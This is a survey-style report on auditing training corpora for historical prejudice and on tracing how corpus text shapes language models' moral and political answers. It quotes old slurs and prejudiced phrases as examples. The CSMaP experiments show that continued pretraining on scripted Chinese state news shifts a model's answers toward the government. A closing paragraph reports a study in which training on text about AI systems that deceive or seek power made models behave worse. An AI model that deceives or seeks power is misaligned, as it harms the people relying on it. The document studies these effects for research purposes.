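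A second experiment gives better evidence that new vocabulary affects the labels. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a recently coined word and the other used an older word with the same meaning. GPT-4o labelled the two sentences differently in 9.4% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 14.9%, and Perspective in 2.9%. When the labels differ, at least one must be wrong. But the researchers did not test swapping one older word for another, so some of the models may be sensitive to any change of wording.

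### What the errors do to an audit

Even a small amount of old text can distort an audit. Suppose 5% of a corpus of 100,000 documents is historical text, the rest is web text, and 1% of the documents in each group are toxic. A classifier finds 80% of the toxic documents, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on web text and 10% on old text.

| | Web text | Old text | Whole corpus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
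| Documents | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Truly toxic | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Toxic and flagged | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Harmless but flagged | 941 | 495 | 1,436 |
| All flagged | 1,701 | 535 | 2,236 |
| Reported prevalence | 1.8% | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 45% | 7% | 36% |

Old text makes up 5% of the corpus but 24% of the flagged documents. An auditor who relied on the raw counts would report more than twice the true prevalence of toxic documents in the whole corpus. The auditor would also conclude that old text is six times as toxic as web text, when the two are equally toxic. Correcting the old text's figure with the false-alarm rate measured on web text would increase the error, raising the figure from 10.7% to 12.3%.

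If a developer deleted every flagged document, the corpus would lose 10.7% of its old text and 1.8% of its web text. In the old text, the filter would delete about 12 harmless documents for each toxic one, compared with slightly more than one in the web text. It would be more likely to delete Bible verses and crime reports than a politely worded notice of a slave sale.

An auditor could not tell from the number of flags how much prejudice the classifier had missed. If it found only 40% of the 50 toxic old documents, it would miss 30 of them, but the number of old documents flagged would fall only from 535 to 515.

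Johansen and colleagues recommend correcting such errors with a random sample that experts have labelled. Suppose historians read 1,000 of the old documents and find 10 that are toxic, while the classifier flags 107 of the same documents. The classifier overstates the prevalence in the sample by 9.7 percentage points, so the auditor subtracts 9.7 points from the classifier's figure for all the old text and gets 1%.

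Johansen and colleagues tried the method on 1920 data for 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm. A program that guessed each person's gender from their name put the pay gap between men and women at 0.71 on a logarithmic scale, when the true figure was 0.82. Correcting the estimate with the recorded gender of 326 randomly chosen taxpayers brought it to 0.81.

The method saves little work when a classifier is very poor. In the invented example, the corrected figure is 1%, plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points of sampling error. The historians' labels alone also give 1%, but with a margin of 0.6 points, so the auditor would do better to ignore the classifier.

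### Present standards or those of the time

The experts who label such a sample must decide what counts as offensive. An archivist interviewed for *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) described a record in which a person called themselves a "Highland traveler", a term now considered derogatory. By present standards the record contains offensive language, although the writer was not insulting anyone. Using the standards of the time is more troubling for the notice offering an enslaved girl for sale, which could be labeled inoffensive because a newspaper thought it fit to print.

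One argument for judging old text by present standards is that the model will be used by people today. A nineteenth-century book in Chronoberg describes the Irish as mostly "filthy and diseased", and a chatbot that repeated this would insult Irish people now, even if the remark was ordinary when it was written.

It is also often unclear whose standards "the standards of the time" were. Borenstein and colleagues point out that European colonisers wrote most of the Caribbean newspapers and that few people except affluent white men could afford to advertise in them. The enslaved people described in the notices had no newspaper in which to print their own standards.

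The case for period standards is strongest when an auditor wants to know what a text argues. In the 1840s, both abolitionists and slaveholders used the word "negro". Labels based on modern usage would put their texts in the same category, even though they disagreed about slavery. Modern standards also change, so audits of the same corpus ten years apart might produce different prevalence figures.

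Archivists also have reason to keep old language because it serves as evidence. One participant in the 2025 study wanted catalogues to keep outdated terms because they document trans history. *Institutional Books* (2026), which covers a large collection of Harvard Library books, similarly keeps the texts in their original form and warns readers about language that is "outdated, offensive, or harmful today". The warning also applies to the library's own catalogue descriptions, some of which are decades old.

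An auditor can resolve part of the dispute by separating what a text meant when it was written from how to judge it. Both sides need the original meaning, because someone who thinks "They carry faggots" is about gay men can't judge the sentence by any standard. The two sides disagree about which standard to use, and the better choice depends on the purpose. A developer deciding what a chatbot should learn to repeat has good reason to use present standards, while an auditor comparing authors' positions needs to know how their contemporaries would have understood those positions.

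An auditor can record both verdicts, but needs a date for each text and people who know the period. Dates are often missing or wrong. Project Gutenberg often gives the year a book was digitised, so Hegde and colleagues looked the books up in Open Library, an online catalogue. Open Library had the right year for 49 of 100 test books and was within five years for about three quarters.

People who can label old text reliably may be hard to find. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) describes a project in which human annotators often disagreed about whether a historical source was positive or negative.

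## Methods built for historical text

Researchers have tried to avoid these errors by training classifiers on old text, tracking how word meanings changed, and training language models on text from one period. The last two methods require a reliable date for each text, which is often hard to get.

### Celadon, a classifier for Common Corpus

Arnett and colleagues built the classifier Celadon after existing toxicity classifiers did badly on Common Corpus. It gives each passage five scores: four for bias (about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability) and one for violence. The scale is meant to separate mention from endorsement. A passage that mentions a stereotype or a violent act objectively should score 0. One that implies a bias scores 1, one that clearly expresses a bias scores 2, and one that promotes hatred or argues for a stereotype scores 3.

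Llama 3.1 labeled two million passages in nine languages. Most scored 0 on every measure, so the team discarded enough of these to reduce them to about half of the data. The team trained Celadon on about 640,000 passages and tested it on 133,000. On one processor, Celadon labels 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes nearly three and a half hours.

All five results tables in the paper have the heading for race, so the table below assumes that they follow the paper's usual order.

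| Dimension | Training passages scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race and origin | 93.4% | 95.1% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 92.7% | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Ability | 97.9% | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 63.8% | 79.9% | 74.5% |

Arnett and colleagues point out that plain accuracy is misleading here. A program that gave every passage a 0 for ability would be right about 98% of the time. Weighted accuracy seems to count each of the four possible scores equally, in which case Celadon's 70% to 75% is well above the 25% expected from guessing. Celadon's most common error is a score one step too low.

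But Llama also wrote the test labels, so the weighted accuracy measures how well Celadon imitates Llama. Where Llama misreads an old text, Celadon scores higher by making the same mistake. The evidence that Llama reads old text correctly comes from about 15 passages that people scored. Arnett and colleagues used these passages to refine Llama's instructions, so they are not an independent test. Even perfect agreement on 15 passages would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. The published passages come from American newspapers, so they provide no evidence about the other eight languages. The team could not afford to pay people to check more labels.

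Some of the scores assigned by hand are doubtful too. A newspaper column advising mothers to exercise and stay slim got a 3 for gender bias, the same score as a text promoting hatred of women. A report about "drunken Indians" got a 0 for bias about origin, although the accompanying note calls the report's description of Native Americans derogatory. An objective description should score 0 by the scale's definition, but an article on the American South got a 2 for race even though its note describes it as objective and critical of the racial division of labour.

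The rule for combining the scores can also miss extreme texts. The team add up the five scores and treat a total of 7 or more as toxic. A total of 4 to 6, or a 3 on one dimension alone, counts as mild. Since each dimension has a maximum of 3, a passage must score above zero on at least three dimensions to reach 7. A tract calling for violence against one race could get the maximum score for both race and violence and still count as mild.

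The team plans to keep mildly toxic passages in the corpus with a content warning and have a language model rewrite the more toxic ones. If a passage contains only a toxic belief, the model may turn it into an argument against that belief. This may be good for a chatbot, but it would mislead an auditor, because text dated to the nineteenth century would contain a modern model's opinions.

In their 2025 paper on Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues describe Celadon as part of the pipeline for filtering its public-domain text. Llama labelled two million samples, which they incorrectly give as the number used to train Celadon. The main text does not state how much text the filter removed or rewrote. They acknowledge that none of their curation methods is fully accurate and suggest that developers use the metadata to leave out collections that worry them. They also note that their program for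 correcting scanning errors sometimes rewrites badly damaged passages instead of restoring them, so even text that Celadon never flagged may contain a modern model's wording.

### The moral associations of words, decade by decade

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) studies single words instead of passages. It uses a separate set of word vectors from Google Books for each decade from 1800 to 1999. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so a word's vector changes as its use does.

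They took "seed" words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary and added an equal number of words that modern people rate as emotionally neutral. For each category, such as virtue or vice, they averaged the vectors of its seed words in a given decade. The probability that another word belongs to category *c* depends on how close it is to that average:

*p*(*c*) ∝ exp(−*d*)

where *d* is the distance between the word's vector and the category's average. If "slavery" were 1.0 units from vice and 1.5 from virtue, its probability of being a vice would be about 0.62.

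To test the method, they removed one seed word at a time and checked whether the others put it in the right category.

| Question about the word | Chance | Accuracy, 1990s | Average accuracy, 1800–1999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it morally relevant? | 50% | 84% | 82% |
| Is it positive or negative? | 50% | 90% | 89% |
| Which of ten moral categories does it belong to? | 10% | 59% | 64% |

The ten categories are the positive and negative sides of the five moral foundations. The method also produces some believable histories for other words. "Slavery" starts on the border between virtue and vice and moves deep into vice, while "democracy" starts negative and becomes positive.

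The accuracy figures are less informative about the past than they look, because the correct answers for 1820 come from a dictionary that psychologists published in 2009. If a seed word had a different moral sense in 1820 and the method detected it, the test would count that as an error. High accuracy across two centuries therefore suggests that the core moral vocabulary has been fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the method works on words that changed, which are the ones an auditor needs help with. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no correct answers for those words. Some of their results also look odd. For example, "cheerfulness" is among the ten nouns that moved most sharply towards the negative side, yet the method puts its modern sense under sanctity, a positive category.

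The method also can't identify what a document argues. Each word has one vector per decade, which blends every use of the word in that decade's books. The 1850s vector for "slavery" combines writing by abolitionists and slaveholders, so a program that scored documents by their words would give "slavery" the same value in both. It would also miss negation, quotation and irony. Seed words are an easy test because psychologists chose them as clear signs of a moral foundation, and most words in a sermon or newspaper aren't. The vectors could still help an auditor decide which entries in a modern word list to distrust for a given decade.

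### Words that became insults

HALTT, a word list that Franzese and colleagues released in November 2026, covers words that became insults but kept a harmless sense. To counter language models' bias towards modern meanings, the researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, each word's dictionary definitions without the word itself and asked whether at least one meaning was offensive and at least one was not. For "faggot", the definitions would include a bundle of sticks and a homophobic slur.

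| Step | Words left |
| --- | --- |
| Combine nine lists of abusive words | 21,263 |
| Keep singular dictionary words of at least four letters | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both an offensive and a neutral sense that occur in old newspapers and modern posts, but not too often | 2,503 |
| Ask a model about the definitions with the word hidden | 522 |
| Ask two models which words were offensive in each era | 23 |
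| Check the remaining words by hand | 19 |

Adding example quotations to the definitions made the masked step nearly useless. The model then kept 97% of the words, apparently because the quotations interfered with its use of the definitions.

The masked step finds words with two kinds of meaning, but it doesn't show whether the offensive meaning is newer. To find out, Franzese and colleagues showed the remaining words to two Gemini models. They asked each model to answer as a linguist of the early twentieth century and, separately, as a modern one, listing the words that were offensive in that linguist's time. A word listed for only one era counted as changed. Because the models could see the words, the bias that masking had removed could return in this step, which matters most for identifying historical change. The instructions for the early linguist also named "retarded" and "snowflake"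 as inoffensive, and both are among the final 19 words.

The answers were also very unstable. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words on average, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Franzese and colleagues pooled ten runs from each model and kept the words that appeared in both pools. All five words they had chosen in advance as a check, including "snowflake" and "karen", were among those kept. They did not measure how many other real changes they missed.

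The 19 words passed a strict and partly random filter, so many more English words have probably changed in this way. "Gay" could not have made the list because it has only three letters. All 19 changed from neutral to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since the old newspapers rarely printed slurs and much of the modern text came from extremist forums. An auditor could use HALTT as a list of words to check by hand, but its frequency counts don't distinguish between a word's senses, so they can't show when "pansy" became an insult.

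### Models trained on one period

A model never trained on modern text can't apply a modern sense to an old word. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five small models from scratch, each on 10 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books from one period between 1750 and 1940. For comparison, they continued pretraining Llama 3, a modern model, on the same books.

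The models then had to complete sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary*. In one, the missing word was "pound", meaning a place where the police keep towed cars, a sense that dates from 1970. The version of Llama 3 with extra training on books from 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first, while the model trained only on those books did not rank it in its top 100. Extra training on old books evidently does not erase what a model learned earlier. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a period model for classical Chinese, makes the same point about MonadGPT, a modern model adapted to old texts.

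The models trained from scratch are less capable, scoring about ten percentage points lower than the adapted Llama 3 on a grammar test. Larger ones now exist, including the 7.24-billion-parameter model that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 in *A Language Model from 1913*. When they asked it about 1,168 later events, it described and dated at most 0.1% of them correctly. This is weak evidence that the training data contained no later text, because even the best version described and dated only 6.2% of the earlier events correctly. The training data could have included a good deal of later text that the model failed to recall.

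Some later text had got into the training data. The model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a journal that the library had catalogued under the year of its first volume. They warn that later social values may also have leaked in and would be harder to detect than facts. Leaked values would be the worst contamination for an auditor who wants to know how a text would have struck readers in 1913.

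None of these projects tested whether a period model can assess toxicity or moral content. The best evidence so far concerns word meanings. Fittschen and colleagues compared how predictable the same word was to each of their five models, and "station" in the railway sense became much more predictable from 1820 onwards. An auditor could use such comparisons to find passages that a modern classifier is likely to misclassify. But a period model also learns the prejudices of its period, so it may help an auditor understand what a slave-sale notice meant without being reliable for assessing whether the notice was acceptable.

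### Dating the documents

A web page's crawl date is weak evidence of when its text was written. Library records can also be misleading, because a reprint may combine a text from 1840 with a preface from 1890 and modern notes. Common Corpus has a field for the date of creation, but the field is blank where the date was unknown.

Fittschen and colleagues dated their books in three steps.

1. They took from Wikidata the authors and writers who had been born in the right period and wrote in English.
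2. They matched these names to the Project Gutenberg catalogue, allowing for small differences in spelling and using birth and death dates where available.
3. They gave Llama 3.3 the title and author of each matched work and asked for the year in which it was written.

To check the third step, they dated 1,054 works by hand. Llama 3.3 was within one year of the right date for 63% of them and within ten years for 81%. If an auditor could rule out every answer more than 50 years off, perhaps by using the author's dates of birth and death, the share within ten years would rise to 88%. That is accurate enough to sort books into periods of several decades, but not to find the year a word changed meaning.

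The test works dated from 1550 to 1850, so the check missed the last 90 years covered by the models' training books. Fittschen and colleagues also doubt that the method would work on less well-documented texts. A model that can date a Dickens novel probably can't date an obscure clergyman's sermon. The method also doesn't use the text itself, so it can't detect a modern introduction.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched the text of about 298,000 Polish documents that catalogues dated to 1800–1918 for words and phrases too recent for that period. "Hitler" occurred in 331 documents. The search terms had to be chosen carefully, because "Stalin" already appeared as a surname in the press of 1914. A date after 1918 in the text did not prove that a document was written later, either, since scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia, and a loan made in 1908 was due to run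 until 1968. For the weaker signs, Kocur therefore also required that a document use a spelling that became standard after 1918.

The audit removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates. At least 90 later texts remained, all translations, because the library had classified each work by the period of the original. They included Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Later text with no modern vocabulary or dates can also pass Kocur's checks. This is a particular problem for moral writing, since a 1950 sermon on obedience might contain no words unknown in 1850.

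### The human validation set an audit would need

To measure how well any of these methods works, an auditor needs passages labelled by people who know the period. The passages should be sampled at random from each period, language and type of publication, with no more than one from any work, so that a much-reprinted book doesn't dominate. The sample should include both passages the classifier flagged and passages it didn't. The auditor must also keep these passages separate from any used to write or adjust the classifier's instructions.

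The readers need the date, the surrounding text and an image of the original page. Kocur tried to correct 20 scanned passages by hand without the page images and could not correct 9 of them, in some cases because the software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns. Readers should be able to mark such a passage as illegible, since forcing them to choose a label would hide the damage.

At least two people should independently label each passage, recording what it meant when it was written, whether it takes a position, whose position that is, and any norm it takes for granted. For the notice offering a young woman for sale, they would record that it treats people as property, though it doesn't argue for slavery. After that, they should judge whether the passage is offensive by present standards and, separately, by those of its time. The auditor should publish the original labels as well as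 the agreed ones, because disagreement between specialists shows where no classifier could be reliably right.

For five periods, a reasonable set might contain 400 flagged and 1,000 unflagged passages from each, or 7,000 in all. The flagged passages would give the classifier's precision in each period to within about five percentage points. If readers found nothing relevant among a period's 1,000 unflagged passages, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all unflagged passages from that period were relevant. If two readers each spent five minutes on every passage, checking one classifier in one language would take nearly 1,200 hours in total, or about seven months of full-time work for one person.

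## Linking a corpus audit to a model's behaviour

Even perfect labels describe only the corpus. To find out whether some of its text affects a model, researchers have looked for overlap (the model's answers and the corpus contain the same words), correlation (models tend to lean the way their corpora lean) and cause (the model would have answered differently if developers had left the text out).

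Suppose a chatbot tells a teenager to obey her parents, and its training corpus contains thousands of sermons with the same advice. The sermons may not be the cause, even if the answer shares a phrase with one of them and models trained on more sermons recommend obedience more often. The advice could instead come from parenting forums, or from cautious example replies that people wrote for post-training, in which case removing every sermon would not change the answer.

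### Tracing the words of an answer

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from one of the OLMo models and, while the user waits, finds passages in it that occur word for word in that model's training data. The index covers all 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching stretch. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
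2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To rank them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. A low product means that the stretch is long, contains rare words, or both.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, picking them at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and snippets that come from the same document.
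5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and the answer.

Finding the stretches takes the most computing, and the tool does it with infini-gram's sorted list. For example, suppose the tool compares the answer "he shalt not steal" with the toy corpus used earlier to explain that index ("thou shalt not kill . he did not kill . thou shalt not steal"). The program finds where the answer would go in the sorted list, which is between "he did not …" and "kill . he …". One of these two neighbours must share the longest beginning with the answer. The first shares "he" and the second shares nothing, so "he" is the longest match from that starting point. Starting from the next word, the program finds "shalt not steal". It then drops "not steal" and "steal", which lie inside that match. An answer of average length (458 tokens) takes about 4.5 seconds.

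Documents that share words with an answer are often about something else. GPT-4o rated the top five documents for each of 98 answers and found only 55% of the documents relevant. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents caused the answer or support it.

### Moral reasoning in six languages

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, applied this kind of tracing to moral reasoning. They gave moral dilemmas to OLMo-2-32B, an open model trained mainly on English, and asked it to reason step by step before deciding. They traced 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 in Chinese, and another 970 across Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

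Farid and colleagues report that about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched training text. On dilemmas that people had written separately in each language, the figure ranged from 1.8% for Hindi to 3.9% for Russian. Correct and incorrect answers had the same overlap, so the model did not seem to get its correct answers by repeating text. They conclude that the model abstracts from its training data instead of reproducing it.

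Without the filter in the tool's second step, the overlap would be close to 100% rather than 3.1%, because nearly every word of an answer occurs somewhere in 4.6 trillion tokens. Even with the filter, 3.1% is surprisingly low. The filter can keep ten matches for a 200-token answer, but 3.1% of that answer is only six tokens, barely enough for one phrase. The figure may instead be the number of matches per token. If so, it is poor evidence against copying, because a 20-token sentence copied whole would count as one match and score only 5%.

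Farid and colleagues also found that 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's step-by-step reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. They take this as further evidence that the model did not reproduce memorised verdicts. But a decision is usually a single word or digit, so it could hardly contain more of the matched text, and a search for distinctive phrases can't detect a verdict of "yes" that the model learned from its corpus.

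If the 3.1% figure is accurate, it rules out wholesale copying but not influence. A model trained on 10,000 sermons could learn from them that children owe their parents obedience and express the idea in words that no preacher used. The overlap would be zero even though the sermons had caused the answer.

An answer can also match a page that did not influence it. The pages that most often matched the Chinese answers included an article about the design of a restaurant, with 585 matches, and two pages about video games. These pages probably shared common phrases with the answers. Other matches were words repeated from the question, or formatting instructions such as "return only a JSON".

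The top pages for English answers look more relevant. They include a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, a debate about utilitarianism, and a pastor's post on whether abortion is comparable to the Holocaust. But a phrase such as "the greatest good for the greatest number" occurs on many pages, so removing the pastor's blog from the corpus would probably not change any of the answers.

For English answers, more than 90% of the retrieved documents came from one large web crawl, compared with about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Among documents with a web address, 97% were in the same language as the answer for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. Much of this overlap is unavoidable, because a search for exact Russian words will mostly find Russian pages.

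Post-training data makes up about 0.05% of the indexed documents but 2.8% of those retrieved for English answers, roughly 50 times its share of the index. The wording of moral reasoning may therefore owe more to post-training than a reader would infer from the raw percentages.

Farid and colleagues argue that models reason about morality in similar ways in different languages even though the matching sources differ. They found the similar reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B, which relied mostly on utilitarian arguments in every language except Hindi, but they traced the sources of a different model, OLMo-2-32B. Nobody outside Alibaba can trace Qwen's answers in this way, because the company has not released the training data.

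### Completing phrases from memory

When a company keeps its training data secret, researchers can still test whether its model completes distinctive phrases from memory. CSMaP found state-coordinated Chinese text in CulturaX, then used this test on three GPT models and two Claude models.

The researchers selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and measured the edit distance between its continuation and the real ending. This is the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, so two 20-character endings could differ by up to seven edits.

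Each model completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, they fell by about half.

The rates don't show how much of the training data is state-coordinated. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, and they are more likely to memorise text that is repeated. CSMaP cites an estimate that GPT-J, an older open model, could reproduce about 1% of its training data. If a model fails to complete a phrase, that is therefore weak evidence that the phrase was absent from its corpus.

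Predictability doesn't explain the result, because the state phrases should have been harder to guess than the ordinary ones. The researchers looked up how the first half of each phrase continued in about 9.5 million documents from CulturaX. Only 6.5% of the state phrases always continued in the same way, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, which included standard copyright notices.

It is harder to tell which documents a model learned the phrases from, because slogans about "Xi Jinping Thought" also appear on pages written outside the government. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is better evidence that their training data included the articles themselves. Neither test measures a model's opinions, since a model that can complete a slogan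 may still criticise the government when asked about it.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's website, reports a repeat of the phrase test with ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Newer and larger models completed more of the phrases, but changes in the method may account for part of the rise. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment and allowed them 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring also accepts a match anywhere in the continuation, which can only raise the rates and gives longer continuations more chances to match. The models still completed state phrases more often than ordinary ones, and this comparison is more reliable because both kinds of phrase were tested the same way.

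### Moral distinctions inside models

Memorised phrases are a small part of what a model learns from a corpus. Yu and colleagues looked for something more general, an internal representation of each of the five moral foundations. They compared seven pretrained-only models with their post-trained versions.

A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Yu and colleagues collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, such as someone defying a parent or boss for authority. They also collected scenarios that broke social conventions without being immoral. They then calculated a direction for each foundation:

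direction = average activations for the foundation's scenarios − average activations for the contrasting scenarios

The further a new text's activations lie along this direction, the more they resemble the activations for the foundation's scenarios. The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content. The directions for all five foundations separated the posts better than chance in all seven pretrained models.

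Yu and colleagues report modest separation, with AUC values above 0.55. For each foundation, they used the model layer with the greatest separation, which tends to inflate the result. The directions existed before post-training, which then altered them. For instance, care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, while all five foundations became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily with the amount added. This shows that the directions can change a model's answers, but not what in the corpus produced the directions.

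Because the directions exist before post-training, they must come from pretraining. The experiment doesn't show which documents produced them, and no one can compare them with an audit of the training corpora, because the companies behind these models have not released the corpora. A direction, like an Mformer score, doesn't show which side a text takes. Repeating the measurement on Olmo 3, whose training data is public, would at least let an auditor check whether the foundations most common in the corpus are also the most distinct in the model.

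### Comparing answers across languages

CSMaP also looked for signs of Chinese state media's influence in commercial models' answers. If a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, state media in its training data should make those answers more favourable to China's government than its English answers.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each came from. Nine research assistants then compared the pairs. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The researchers later found the same pattern when they put questions from real users to several GPT and Claude models.

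They then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in those languages, so it doesn't come from answers in some languages being more favourable to governments in general.

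These results are correlations, as is the match between political documents and models' answers in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. State media is not the only difference between Chinese and English text. Some Chinese writers may praise the government out of patriotism or caution, and censors delete criticism. Companies may also post-train their models more thoroughly in English than in other languages.

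### Changing the training text

Testing for a cause would ideally mean training a large model from scratch several times on different mixtures of text, but CSMaP judged this too expensive. It instead used continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model. CSMaP chose Llama 2 13B because the model's original training data contained very little Chinese and therefore almost no Chinese state media.

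They trained separate copies of the model on three sets of Chinese text.

| Training set | Matched to scripted news on | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted news, which newspapers printed on government orders | – | Tests the effect of state scripts |
| Other news from state-controlled newspapers | Topic, year and length | Shows the effect of state-controlled news without the scripts |
| Chinese web text from CulturaX without state-coordinated passages | Length | Shows the effect of extra Chinese text of any kind |

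Without the two comparison sets, a shift towards the government might only mean that any Chinese text, or any news about Chinese politics, has that effect.

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They gave all the versions the same brief training in following instructions, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a baseline, Llama 2 with only the instruction training, and chose the one more favourable to China. If it chose a version's answers 50% of the time, that would mean no change from the baseline.

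After 6,400 examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets raised that share by less. The differences between answers could be large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline and the fully trained web-text copy both said it was. The copy trained on other state-controlled news said it was not and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

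The 80% is the share of comparisons won, not the share of answers that praised the government. A slightly warmer answer therefore counts as much as a complete reversal. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

The experiment gives strong evidence that the added text caused the shift, but how much of the effect came from the scripts in particular is less certain. The researchers matched the two sets of news only on broad topics such as business and finance, so the articles may still have covered different events. The main experiment also used only one training run for each set, so its margins of error reflect the choice of questions but not chance differences between runs. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which makes a fluke less likely.

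The effect could be much smaller in a commercial model. In this experiment, the scripted news came at the end of pretraining, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. A commercial corpus would mix the scripted news with trillions of other tokens, including far more Chinese text than Llama 2's training data contained. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights instead of the entire model to save computing power. The effect shrank when they translated the instruction examples into Chinese, so post-training in the same language may counteract some of what a model learns from a corpus.

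Training on Chinese text also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese training text. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones, so an audit of only the English part of a corpus could miss text that affects a model's English answers.

An auditor could use the same design to study moral content. To find out whether Victorian sermons on obedience affect a model, the auditor could train one copy on those sermons, another on sermons about other subjects from the same decades, and a third on unrelated Victorian prose. If only the first copy recommended obedience more often than the original model, the sermons' arguments would be the likely cause. If all three did, the cause might be something common to writing of the period, such as norms its writers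 took for granted.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another controlled experiment, which varied text about AI systems rather than about human morals or politics. Models trained on machine-written text about badly behaved AI systems behaved worse, while extra text about well-behaved systems improved their behaviour. Adding the text only late in pretraining also worked, so a developer could test such changes without training a model from the beginning.

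After post-training, however, the model with the extra positive text behaved slightly worse than before. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their added text, which dealt with dangers such as deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, most of which dealt with users' harmful requests. An auditor who tests a model only before post-training could therefore misjudge how much a corpus affects the chatbot that people use.
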